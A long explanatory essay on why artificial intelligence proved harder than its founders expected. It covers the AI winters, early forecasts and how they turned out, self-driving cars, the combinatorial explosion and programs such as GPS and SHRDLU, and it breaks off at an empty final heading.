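# Why AI has repeatedly proved harder than its early researchers expected, and how robots compare with ants

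## The aims of AI and its cycles of optimism and disappointment

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a field of research aimed at building machines that can do things for which people need intelligence, such as reasoning, learning, using language, and perceiving and acting in the physical world. It took its name from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (2016) reviewed early forecasts and found that some of the field's early researchers, though not all, thought human-level machines might need only a couple of decades of work. Those decades passed without such a machine, and twice between the 1970s and the 1990s, governments and companies lost confidence in the field and cut its funding.

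Seventy years after the workshop, progress is fast but very uneven. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). Yet no robot on sale can do all of a household's chores unaided. Robot vacuum cleaners work alone, but they only clean floors. The Norwegian company 1X sells a humanoid robot, NEO, for $20,000 or $499 a month. NEO can open doors, fetch objects and switch on lights by itself, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), from the Russian magazine Компьютерра. For more complex chores, the owner picks a task and a time in an app, and a human operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the robot. Start-ups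 have begun to test other humanoids in homes, but the experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) expected wider adoption to take years.

Newman (2026) described the same gap more generally in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*. Virtually all the visible progress in AI is in knowledge work, meaning work that can be done inside a computer, and robotics has no equivalent of ChatGPT that the public can try. Any explanation of why AI has been harder than its founders expected therefore has to account for its progress in knowledge work as well as the lack of similar visible progress in robotics.

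### Basic terms

AI's founders had a broad aim. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon organised the Dartmouth workshop, and their 1955 funding proposal rested on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can ...". Human-level AI, in this sense, means a machine that can do the full range of what a human mind can do, not just play chess or translate documents. McCarthy later complained, in the abstract of his lecture *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, that slow progress had led many to redefine AI, sometimes by leaving to humans parts of a task that a human-level program ought to do itself.

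Symbolic AI was the dominant approach until the 1990s, when methods that learn from data began to displace it. Its programs reason by applying explicit rules to symbols, which stand for things, properties and relations. At the workshop, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw presented an early example, the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in mathematical logic. Ray Solomonoff, one of the participants, remembered that "it felt like it was magic". The symbolic approach works well where people can write down everything relevant, as they can in logic. It works less well where a program needs the background knowledge that people accumulate over a lifetime and take for granted. The philosopher James Moor said in The Dartmouth's *AI conference returns to college after 50 yrs* (2006) that one can tell a machine that something is a stairway, but the machine does not go on to think about walking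 up or down it.

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths come from data. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. A training procedure sets the connection strengths, so the programmer does not write rules for the task. The procedure compares the network's output with the correct output for an example, changes the strengths slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples. These examples, called the training data, may be photographs with captions, pages of text, or recordings of a person steering a robot's arms.

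Generalisation means performing well in situations that differ from those in the training data. A network can do well on its training data without generalising, because it may rely on features that merely accompany the right answer. If every cow in its training photographs stands on grass, it may rely on the grass and then miss a cow on a beach. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, described such shortcuts as one source of brittleness, the tendency of AI systems to make unpredictable errors when circumstances change. Current robots have a version of this problem. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that the most advanced systems can perform complex tasks they have encountered before but are highly likely to fail at anything outside their training data.

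A robot is a physical machine, controlled by a program, that senses its surroundings and adjusts how it moves or handles things in response. This adjustment distinguishes it from a fixed automatic machine such as a dishwasher, which runs the same cycle whatever is put inside. Most robots do not look like people.

### The two AI winters

An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and confidence after AI has failed to meet expectations. Historians usually count two, the first from about 1974 to 1980 and the second from about 1987 into the 1990s.

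Several critical reviews led up to the first downturn in AI. In 1966 a committee of seven scientists set up by the US government to assess machine translation issued a sceptical report, which led the government to cut its funding of the subject sharply. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which showed that an early kind of neural network, the perceptron, could solve only a very limited class of problems. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave Britain's Science Research Council a pessimistic survey of the whole field, and the British government used it as grounds for ending support for AI research at most universities. Mitchell also cites a similarly negative review for the US Department of Defense at around the same time. Funding and enthusiasm fell in both countries.

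Funding for AI recovered in the early 1980s. Companies bought expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists to problems in one domain. Japan announced its Fifth Generation project to develop a new type of computer built around ambitious AI abilities. The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Department of Defense spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Research on neural networks also revived.

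Some researchers foresaw the next collapse. The phrase "AI winter" dates from a panel discussion at the field's main American conference in 1984, where the computer scientist Drew McDermott imagined what would happen if expectations proved too high. Start-ups would fail, funding would disappear, and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". About five years later, much of this had come true. Expert systems had proved brittle because their rules left out common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, people and causes that the specialists who wrote the rules used without stating it. The Japanese and American programmes ran into similar trouble. Lisp Machines, Inc., which built computers for the programming language AI researchers favoured, went bankrupt in 1987. Mitchell, who finished her doctorate in 1990, recalls being advised to leave the words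 "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

The disappointment of the second winter extended beyond symbolic AI to neural networks. In the 1980s and 1990s, neural networks worked on relatively simple examples, but researchers could not get them to scale up to complex problems. A winter does not show that the approach out of favour was a dead end, because the loss of confidence may be as badly calibrated as the optimism before it. Funders and researchers turned away from neural networks after 1969, but these networks are the basis of nearly everything AI has achieved since 2010.

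### The rise of deep learning

During the 1990s and 2000s, many researchers worked on machine learning, the development of programs that build predictive models from data. They mostly drew on statistics, aimed at specific tasks, and were often quick to say that their work was not AI.

Around 2010 deep learning began to outperform other branches of machine learning. It uses neural networks with many layers of units, each layer working on the output of the one before. Researchers had had such networks since the 1970s. Mitchell attributes their later success to three things that arrived at roughly the same time: huge datasets gathered from the web, fast chips that perform many calculations in parallel, and better training methods. Within a decade deep networks had produced major advances in speech recognition, translation, image recognition, game playing and the prediction of protein structures.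 Because the data, chips and methods arrived together, it is hard to tell which shortage had been holding neural networks back.

In mid-2021, before the release of ChatGPT, Mitchell expected the cycle of springs and winters to continue. She thought AI was advancing in relatively narrow areas and that the path to human-level AI remained unclear. By late 2026, a third winter had not arrived, and the areas of advance had become much broader. Her account of what went wrong in the earlier cycles does not depend on her forecast.

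### "Harder than we thought"

In July 2006 five of the original participants returned to Dartmouth for the workshop's fiftieth anniversary. According to Mitchell, McCarthy said there that "AI was harder than we thought." She takes the quotation from a 2013 book on data analysis, so the wording may not be exact, but it agrees with what McCarthy wrote elsewhere. In his lecture abstract, he called it unsurprising that human-level AI "has proved to be difficult and progress has been slow", but insisted that there had been definite progress.

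He also spoke frankly about the workshop at a symposium the day after the anniversary meeting ended, according to notes from AAAI (2006), the American society of AI researchers. He said the organisers had wanted the participants to work on AI together for two months and had hoped for substantial advances. But the Rockefeller Foundation gave them half the money they had asked for, and the participants arrived with their own research agendas and largely kept to them.

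McCarthy's sentence leaves open why the founders misjudged the difficulty. Researchers and critics have proposed six main causes:

- Some methods that solve small problems fail on large ones, because the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially with the size of the problem (a combinatorial explosion).
- People see, walk and make sense of everyday situations without noticing how they do it, so researchers underestimated how much skill and knowledge these abilities require.
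- Misleading signals, including ambitious names for programs, selective demonstrations and competition for funding, made progress look greater than it was.
- Computers were too weak, with far too little speed and memory for human-level performance whatever program they ran.
- AI programs mostly lacked bodies, and intelligence may depend on having a body that acts in the world and feels the results.
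- Learning programs lacked data, because nobody had yet collected enough examples of the abilities in question.

These causes can all be true at once, and some overlap, but they do not all have the same remedy. If weak computers were the only problem, faster chips should have been enough to fix it, but no increase in speed would make up for a missing body or a lack of recorded examples.

### Three meanings of "ant-level"

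One way to separate the causes is to compare robots with a small-brained animal. An ant has roughly 250,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human, yet it finds food, carries it home and walks over rough ground. If robots cannot match an ant, the reason is unlikely to be that they lack the computing power of a human brain. But whether a machine has reached "ant-level" depends on whether the term means computing power, one skill, or the ant's whole range of behaviour.

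Ant-level computing power means that a computer performs as many operations per second as an ant's brain. The comparison depends on what counts as an operation. If, for illustration, each of 250,000 neurons has 1,000 connections and each connection passes on a signal 100 times a second, counting one operation per signal gives 25 billion operations a second, which an ordinary laptop can manage. If imitating a signal properly takes a hundred operations, the figure becomes 2.5 trillion, which would need a graphics chip. Both figures describe only hardware. Mitchell quotes an estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain, which applies only "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". The same condition applies to ants, since a computer can have enough power for the task but no program that uses it.

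Ant-level performance at one skill means that a robot does one thing as well as an ant, such as returning to its starting point after a long and winding search. This is the easiest kind of claim to test, since an experimenter can measure how far from the starting point each ends up. But this measurement reveals little about how the robot finds its way. A robot with a satellite receiver may return more accurately than any ant, using a network of satellites that the ant does without. Success at one skill also does not imply that others will follow. Critics of AI use the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that success on a narrow task is a step along a continuous path to general intelligence.

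An ant-level range of behaviour is much more demanding. A single ant can find its way home, climb over leaves and gravel, pick up awkwardly shaped objects, follow scent trails, recognise its nestmates, dig, fight, and right itself after a fall. It switches between these activities as needed, and nobody has to recharge it or free it when it gets stuck. A robot would need a body, senses and programs suited to all these tasks, and would have to perform them in places its designers had never seen. A wheeled robot with a good graphics chip and a satellite receiver could have ant-level computing power and be better than an ant at getting home, but still be unable to get past a fallen branch.

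## What researchers predicted and what happened

The belief that AI's founders expected too much rests on about a dozen quotations, which later writers have often repeated without context. Some of these predictions were as bold as their reputation suggests. Others were vaguer or more cautious, and a journalist may have invented at least one.

### The main forecasts, 1950 to 1970

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) made the earliest of these predictions. He had proposed the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. In November 1957 Herbert Simon made four ten-year predictions in a speech he had written with Allen Newell. The speech was published as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Several more forecasts followed in the 1960s.

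| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | After five minutes of questions, interrogators will tell the computer from the person correctly at most 70 per cent of the time | About 2000 | Missed; met by 2025 |
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955 | "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" | Summer 1956 | Debatable |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer "will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | 1997 |
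| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | 1996 at the earliest |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will write music that critics accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | No agreed date |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of statements about them | 1967 | Missed |
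| Simon, 1960 | Machines will be capable of "doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Not reached |
| Shannon, 1961 | Something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame" | 1971 to 1976 | Missed |
| MIT Summer Vision Project, 1966 | A program that names the objects in a camera image | End of summer 1966 | Missed; reliable only in the 2010s |
| Minsky, 1967 | "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" | "Within a generation" | Missed by the 1990s; largely true by 2026 |
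| Attributed to Minsky, 1970 | "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" | 1973 to 1978 | Missed, but Minsky denied saying it |

Turing's forecast is the most precise. A program can meet his standard even if interrogators do noticeably better than chance, because random guesses are right half the time. He also specified a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes, which was about 6,000 times the capacity of the computer then working at Manchester. Home computers had about that much memory by 2000, but nobody had written a program that met his standard. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had interrogators hold five-minute conversations with a person and a language model at the same time. When the model was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a human persona, the interrogators correctly identified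 the person only 27 per cent of the time.

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) promised less than people sometimes suppose, and it is weak evidence of overconfidence. It listed four problems: getting machines to use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. The organisers thought that a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer. Newell, Simon and Shaw could fairly have called their Logic Theorist such an advance, although they had done most of the work before they arrived. The forecast also depended on the participants working as a group, which they never did.

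Simon and Newell made bolder predictions on little evidence. According to the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon pointed to a program that proved theorems, another that had learned to tell an O from an A, and a computer that played "a pretty fair game of checkers". A computer in Illinois composed music using Palestrina's counterpoint. Simon warned his audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few", but he still predicted that in a "visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

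The chess prediction is the only one whose outcome nearly everyone agrees on. In 1996 a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. If that counts as an important theorem, the prediction came true 29 years late. But people, not the program, had come up with the conjecture, and someone with a stricter standard of importance might choose a later result. For music, Simon did not specify how many critics had to agree, and he reported that a competent judge already found the Illinois computer's work aesthetically interesting. This vagueness is common. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser tried to score old long-range forecasts and found many too imprecise to judge.

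The forecast about "any work" is often dated to 1965, when Simon reprinted it. Mitchell traces it to Simon's 1960 book *The New Science of Management Decision*, which gives 1980 as the deadline. The surrounding passage is about comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party does best to specialise in what it does relatively well, even if the other party is better at everything. Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs requiring "flexible manipulation of those parts of the environment that are relatively rough", such as some manual work and operating earth-moving equipment. He also expected them to keep some face-to-face service jobs.

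Open Philanthropy argues that this context makes it unclear whether Simon was predicting human-level AI. But comparative advantage determines which jobs it pays to automate, and Simon separately said that machines would be technologically capable of doing all of them. The context therefore qualifies his forecast about employment more than his forecast about machines. It also shows that he recognized in 1960 that rough physical surroundings would be relatively hard for machines, although he underestimated how hard.

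Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made both optimistic and cautious predictions about AI. His remark about science-fiction robots comes from a 1961 recording that Mitchell cites. In a panel discussion the same year, he said that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer, which could be very difficult to invent. In 1963 he wrote that machines becoming smarter than people was "a long way in the future". These statements are compatible if he was imagining a robot that could move around and react but had no great intelligence. Even so, laboratories had nothing close to such a robot by 1976.

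Seymour Papert's July 1966 memo on the Summer Vision Project set out what he thought students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could achieve in a few months. The students' programs would first separate likely objects from the background, then describe their shapes, and finally name the objects by matching them to a list of known ones. Papert planned to start with simple objects such as balls and bricks and move on to harder ones in August. Programs that could reliably name everyday objects in ordinary photographs arrived more than forty years later, with deep learning.

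Marvin Minsky, who helped to found MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He was 33, and he died in 2016 without seeing it. His 1967 forecast covered only "intellect" and gave machines a generation, and it looks more premature than wrong. By 2026 AI systems were writing software and helping to prove famous conjectures, but they had done nothing comparable by the end of the 1990s, when a generation had passed.

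Two of the most extravagant forecasts reached the public through journalists. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron to become able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence". The report gave no date for this. In 1970 Brad Darrach wrote in Life magazine that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, and that other researchers commonly said fifteen. Minsky promptly denied having made the prediction and later called the quotation "made up".

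Other evidence counts against Darrach. His article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, described it hurrying from office to office. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that the team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach because they were changing computers at the time. Darrach also suggested that the robot could explore the moon for months on its own, when according to the historian Daniel Crevier it could barely navigate straight corridors, and he called Alan Turing "Ronald". The Life quotation is therefore too unreliable to show whether Minsky was cautious in 1970. Minsky later said that he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, but Open Philanthropy found no record of his endorsing that range before 1981.

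The mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaking colleague of Turing's, guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year in which machines would take over the most difficult problems of science. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. The goal was thus 20 years away in 1959, 16 in 1962 and 24 in 1970. In 1962 he also thought that the main problem was perhaps to match the latent intelligence of a small lizard, after which building the equivalent of a human baby would mostly take more money.

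### How late was computer chess?

Chess is the best case for measuring how far off a forecast was. In a speech published in January 1958, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ on 11 May 1997, the date Hoekenga gives in *Mind over Machine*. That was 39 years after publication, 3.9 times as long as they had predicted. Counting from the speech itself, in November 1957, makes it 3.95 times. Simon said he had been off by a factor of four, according to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*.

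The same calculation is impossible for a goal that nobody has reached, because the actual time is still unknown. Simon allowed 20 years from 1960 for machines that could do any human work. By 2026, 66 years had passed, so the ratio was at least 3.3, and this minimum rises every year. Comparing it with the 3.9 for chess is misleading, because the chess forecast looks worse even though machines have reached that goal. Averaging only the completed goals would leave out the worst misjudgements, because those goals tend to be the easier ones. Multiplying Simon's 20 years by 3.9 would move his date to 2038, but nothing about chess implies that other kinds of work should overrun by the same proportion.

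Chess also had an agreed scale of progress, which human-level AI lacks. The chess master David Levy (1997) compared two decades of predictions with two extrapolations, one based on how many positions computers examined per second and the other on their yearly gains in playing strength. A forecaster in the 1980s could plot such gains and estimate when computers would reach the champion's level. Nobody had an equivalent graph for common sense or for the ability to do any job.

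Some early researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would reveal the core of human intellectual behaviour, according to a 1983 history quoted by Open Philanthropy. Simon was more measured by the time Deep Blue beat Kasparov. He and Munakata wrote in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997, with Seirawan) that computers could match highly expert humans in domains like chess but were "still far behind people in performing in complex everyday environments".

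### What larger collections of forecasts show

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed a large collection of predictions, because a dozen famous quotations cannot show whether AI researchers in general forecast badly. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature and gathered 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if a forecaster named a year with a 50 per cent likelihood, he took that year.

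Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect AI forecasts to be poor. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they repeat similar tasks and soon learn whether they were right, but someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait decades to find out. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", which is work whose steps are already known, from "insight", which requires new ideas. People can often estimate how long grind will take, but nobody knows how to do the same for insight. For example, they thought it extremely hard to predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved.

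Experts' forecasts were often fifty years apart. The most common forecast was that AI was about twenty years away. Of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34 per cent) placed it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39 per cent). The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 had chosen a date within five years of it.

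Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than amateurs, but this part of their analysis contained a mistake. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority, not whether the forecaster was an expert. Several people, including Good and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

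When Armstrong then compared the forecasts by the forecasters' actual fields, the groups no longer looked alike. Among forecasts by researchers working on general intelligence, 54 per cent placed human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27 per cent for other AI researchers, 47 per cent for futurists and 13 per cent for everyone else. The groups were small. After the correction, the forecasts still show some preference for dates about a generation away, but the claim that expertise makes no difference no longer holds.

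*Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, by AI Impacts, explains a separate flaw in the comparison with failed forecasts. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years, and that it has not arrived by the end of 2010. All of the 1980 forecasts have failed, along with two-thirds of those from 1990 and one-third of those from 2000. Ten-year forecasts make up half of the failures but only a third of all the forecasts. Failed forecasts therefore predict shorter waits than average even if people's forecasting habits never change. If the failures in a real collection resemble the whole collection, the older forecasts probably differed from the newer ones, so one cannot assume that the newer ones share their errors.

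A more direct comparison suggests that the early public forecasters were unusually optimistic. AI Impacts cleaned the collection for *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, removing duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries and adding some missing forecasts, which left 65 forecasts. All six from before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years away, and 30 years was the median for the collection. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be 1 in 64.

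### Were the famous forecasts typical?

Six people who chose to publish a date may not represent their colleagues. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Open Philanthropy's review, read histories of AI and traced many forecasts to their original sources. He found that most early publications on AI gave no timetable, and he suspected that sceptics had less reason to write one down. Of the 65 forecasts he examined in the cleaned collection, only five came from the earliest AI scientists, while 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s and 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses five well-known cases. Such case studies can help explain individual errors but cannot establish how common those errors were.

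Muehlhauser found several people who were cautious. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. He allowed 15 years before then for people and computers to work closely together, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". At the 1961 panel, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, described the limits of existing programs. McCarthy objected that Pierce's general picture was "almost completely false". Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day, the IBM 704, could read printed letters faster than a person if programmed properly. Pierce replied that these were "nice bets" but asked how long they would have to wait.

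The best evidence of what ordinary researchers expected is a 1972 survey by the British computer scientist Donald Michie, reported the following year. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. Twenty-seven per cent expected it within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that. Most were far less optimistic than Simon or Minsky. According to AI Impacts, surveys in later decades have also tended to be less optimistic than public statements by similar people, giving dates about ten years later.

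The survey does not settle what researchers believed at the height of the optimism, because by 1972 the critical reviews of machine translation and perceptrons had already appeared. Some respondents may have given earlier dates if Michie had asked them in 1962. The most optimistic forecasters included McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon, who built the leading American research groups. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. The record shows that several of the field's leaders badly underestimated the difficulty. This is a narrower claim than the usual one, because many of their colleagues either expected slower progress or published no forecast.

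### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a modern comparison, with much shorter deadlines. People already hoped for them in 1984, when Drew McDermott imagined an AI winter and included the possibility that "autonomous vehicles fail to roll". In the 2010s many companies and journalists predicted success by 2020, and Mitchell collected their predictions. The Guardian ran a headline in 2015 saying that readers would become permanent backseat drivers from 2020, and in 2016 Business Insider forecast 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. Several car makers chose the same target. In 2019 Elon Musk said that in a year Tesla would have more than a million cars with full self-driving software.

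None of these predictions came true on time. Cars that could steer and brake by themselves were common by 2020, but the driver still had to watch the road. In 2021 Tesla told California's vehicle regulator that the software it sold as "Full Self-Driving" was not capable of autonomous driving.

Driverless taxis did begin to carry the public on a very small scale in October 2020, when Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, opened a service with nobody at the wheel in suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo's main American rival, Cruise, lost its permit to run driverless cars in California in 2023, after one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the next year. Waymo kept expanding, and by late 2025 it had about 2,500 vehicles and carried paying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.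 The Chinese company Baidu ran driverless taxis in several cities in China. Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat.

How late self-driving cars are depends on the goal. A driverless taxi service in part of one city met the 2020 deadline. At the end of 2025, private owners still could not buy a car that would drive anywhere unsupervised. By then Musk's one-year forecast had overrun at least six times. Waymo had 2,500 vehicles, while Business Insider had forecast 10 million self-driving cars for 2020.

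Robotaxi companies made the problem easier by choosing where their cars would drive. Waymo maps an area in detail and tests its cars there before opening a service, and its staff can advise a car remotely in confusing situations. These precautions are sensible and have produced a useful form of transport, but they also reduce the number of unfamiliar situations that the software must handle alone. A competent human driver, by contrast, can rent a car in an unfamiliar city and drive it out of the airport within minutes.

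## Programs that solved small problems but not large ones

Most AI programs of the 1950s and 1960s solved problems by search, which means trying sequences of actions until one reaches the goal. They did well on puzzles but badly on almost anything larger. Much of the difference arose because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of actions needed.

### How the possibilities multiply

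A search program starts from a description of the current situation, called a state. In chess, the state includes the position of every piece and whose turn it is. The program lists the actions the rules allow, works out the state each would lead to, and repeats this for each new state. The result is a tree of possible futures. If there are b choices at each step, a tree d steps deep contains bᵈ sequences of actions (b multiplied by itself d times).

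With 10 choices at each step, there are 100,000 possible sequences of 5 steps, and a computer that checks a billion sequences a second can check them all in a ten-thousandth of a second. There are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps, which would take the same computer over 3,000 years. Because of this growth, called the combinatorial explosion, better hardware barely helps. A computer a thousand times faster could look only three steps further ahead in the same time.

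Many puzzles can be solved without trying every sequence of moves, because different sequences lead back to the same few states. In one old puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two people, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank where there are missionaries. The boat can carry five different loads, and the shortest solution takes 11 crossings, so there are up to 5¹¹ (about 49 million) sequences to try. But only 20 arrangements of the people and the boat are safe. A program that keeps a list of the arrangements it has already examined can solve the puzzle almost at once.

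### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon knew that their programs could not try every possibility. They had noticed that students working on logic problems used rules of thumb, called heuristics, such as replacing a long expression with a shorter one. These often helped but did not guarantee a solution. Their Logic Theorist relied on heuristics, and in 1957 they began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS), which was meant to apply the same kind of reasoning to many sorts of problem.

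The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, quotes the everyday example that the developers of the General Problem Solver (GPS) used to explain it. A parent wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the present state and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce. The car will not start because it needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but its staff do not know that the parent needs one, so the parent telephones. GPS worked in the same way. It compared the current state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an action that would reduce it. If something prevented that action, removing the obstacle became a new goal. This greatly reduced the search, because the program considered only actions relevant to the difference it had picked out.

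GPS solved the missionaries and cannibals puzzle and exercises in logic. By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had extended it to eleven kinds of task, including simple calculus. But for each kind, a person first had to define the states, the actions, the differences that mattered and the actions that could reduce them. For GPS to solve the nursery-school problem, someone would have had to supply the relevant facts about cars, batteries and telephones, and leave out the thousands of irrelevant facts about cars.

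People also did some of the sorting in the logic exercises. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that when Newell, Shaw and Simon added a planning method, they themselves divided the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus was hostile to their work, but he was quoting their own description.

Newell and Simon announced in 1958 that intuition, insight and learning no longer belonged only to humans. Four years later Newell admitted that most of the problems of organising problem-solving programs remained at least partly unsolved. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, linked the failed forecasts directly to the General Problem Solver (GPS). Its inventors had believed that any problem-solving ability would fit their scheme. He thought they might have met their deadlines if they had been right.

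### SHRDLU

Around 1970 Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote a program called SHRDLU that held typed conversations in English about a simulated table top. The table held coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, which a simulated arm could move. SHRDLU carried out commands, queried those that were impossible or ambiguous, and answered questions about what it had done earlier and why.

SHRDLU handled language well because it could check each interpretation against its world. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could mean that the pyramid is already on a block and should go into the box, or that the block is in the box and the pyramid should go on top of it. SHRDLU could look up whether a blue pyramid was standing on a block, which took little search because its world had so few objects.

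In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), Lighthill found Winograd's thesis original and a pleasure to read. He also observed that a large computer and very sophisticated programming were only just enough for a slow conversation about a table top. Extending the method to a much wider world would lead to a combinatorial explosion, because the program would have more objects to check and more facts to combine.

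Besides search, another obstacle was the amount of knowledge a program needed. SHRDLU had every relevant fact about its blocks, but nobody could supply all the facts a program would need in a kitchen, such as that "put the kettle on" means to boil water. SHRDLU's arm also never dropped a block, because both were simulated. Winograd did not find a way to extend the program to everyday conversation, and by the mid-1980s he had become a critic of the approach behind it.

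### Lighthill's argument and the replies

Lighthill, a mathematician best known for his work on fluids, had no background in AI and spent two months reading and talking to researchers. He singled out one general cause of the field's disappointments, the "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion".

Lighthill argued that general methods, such as proving theorems from a set of axioms, have to search through combinations of facts, and that the number of combinations grows far faster than the number of facts. Faster computers, he said, do not help for long. Programs succeeded because people had given them a large amount of knowledge about one subject. His examples included DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, and chess programs, which judged positions by formulas that people had devised. He concluded that the intelligence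 in such programs was human, and that success in one subject brought a general-purpose machine no closer. He supported work on practical automation and on computer models of the brain, but saw little value in the general research that was supposed to connect them.

The Science Research Council printed several replies with Lighthill's report. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, wrote that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and had developed heuristics to deal with it. He considered Lighthill's pessimism "almost an act of faith" because nobody could yet tell how much heuristics could achieve. But he conceded that no way of getting a program to create its own heuristics was in sight.

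Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, mostly agreed with Lighthill. His example of a heuristic was to travel from Cambridge to Edinburgh by going first to London, which is not always the best route but saves looking at every road in England. Needham did mention one general principle, a theorem that Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. They described a search method that is certain to find the shortest route if its estimates of the remaining distance are never too high. The theorem applies to any subject, but it does not provide the estimates.

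McCarthy also insisted that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, though he admitted that some had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general-purpose heuristics. This correction is fair, because the early researchers knew about the explosion but overestimated how much a few rules of thumb would reduce it. Lighthill reported a general view that the twentieth century would not produce broad systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge, and he was right about that near future. His longer-term case was weaker because it depended on people continuing to supply the heuristics.

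### What NP-completeness added

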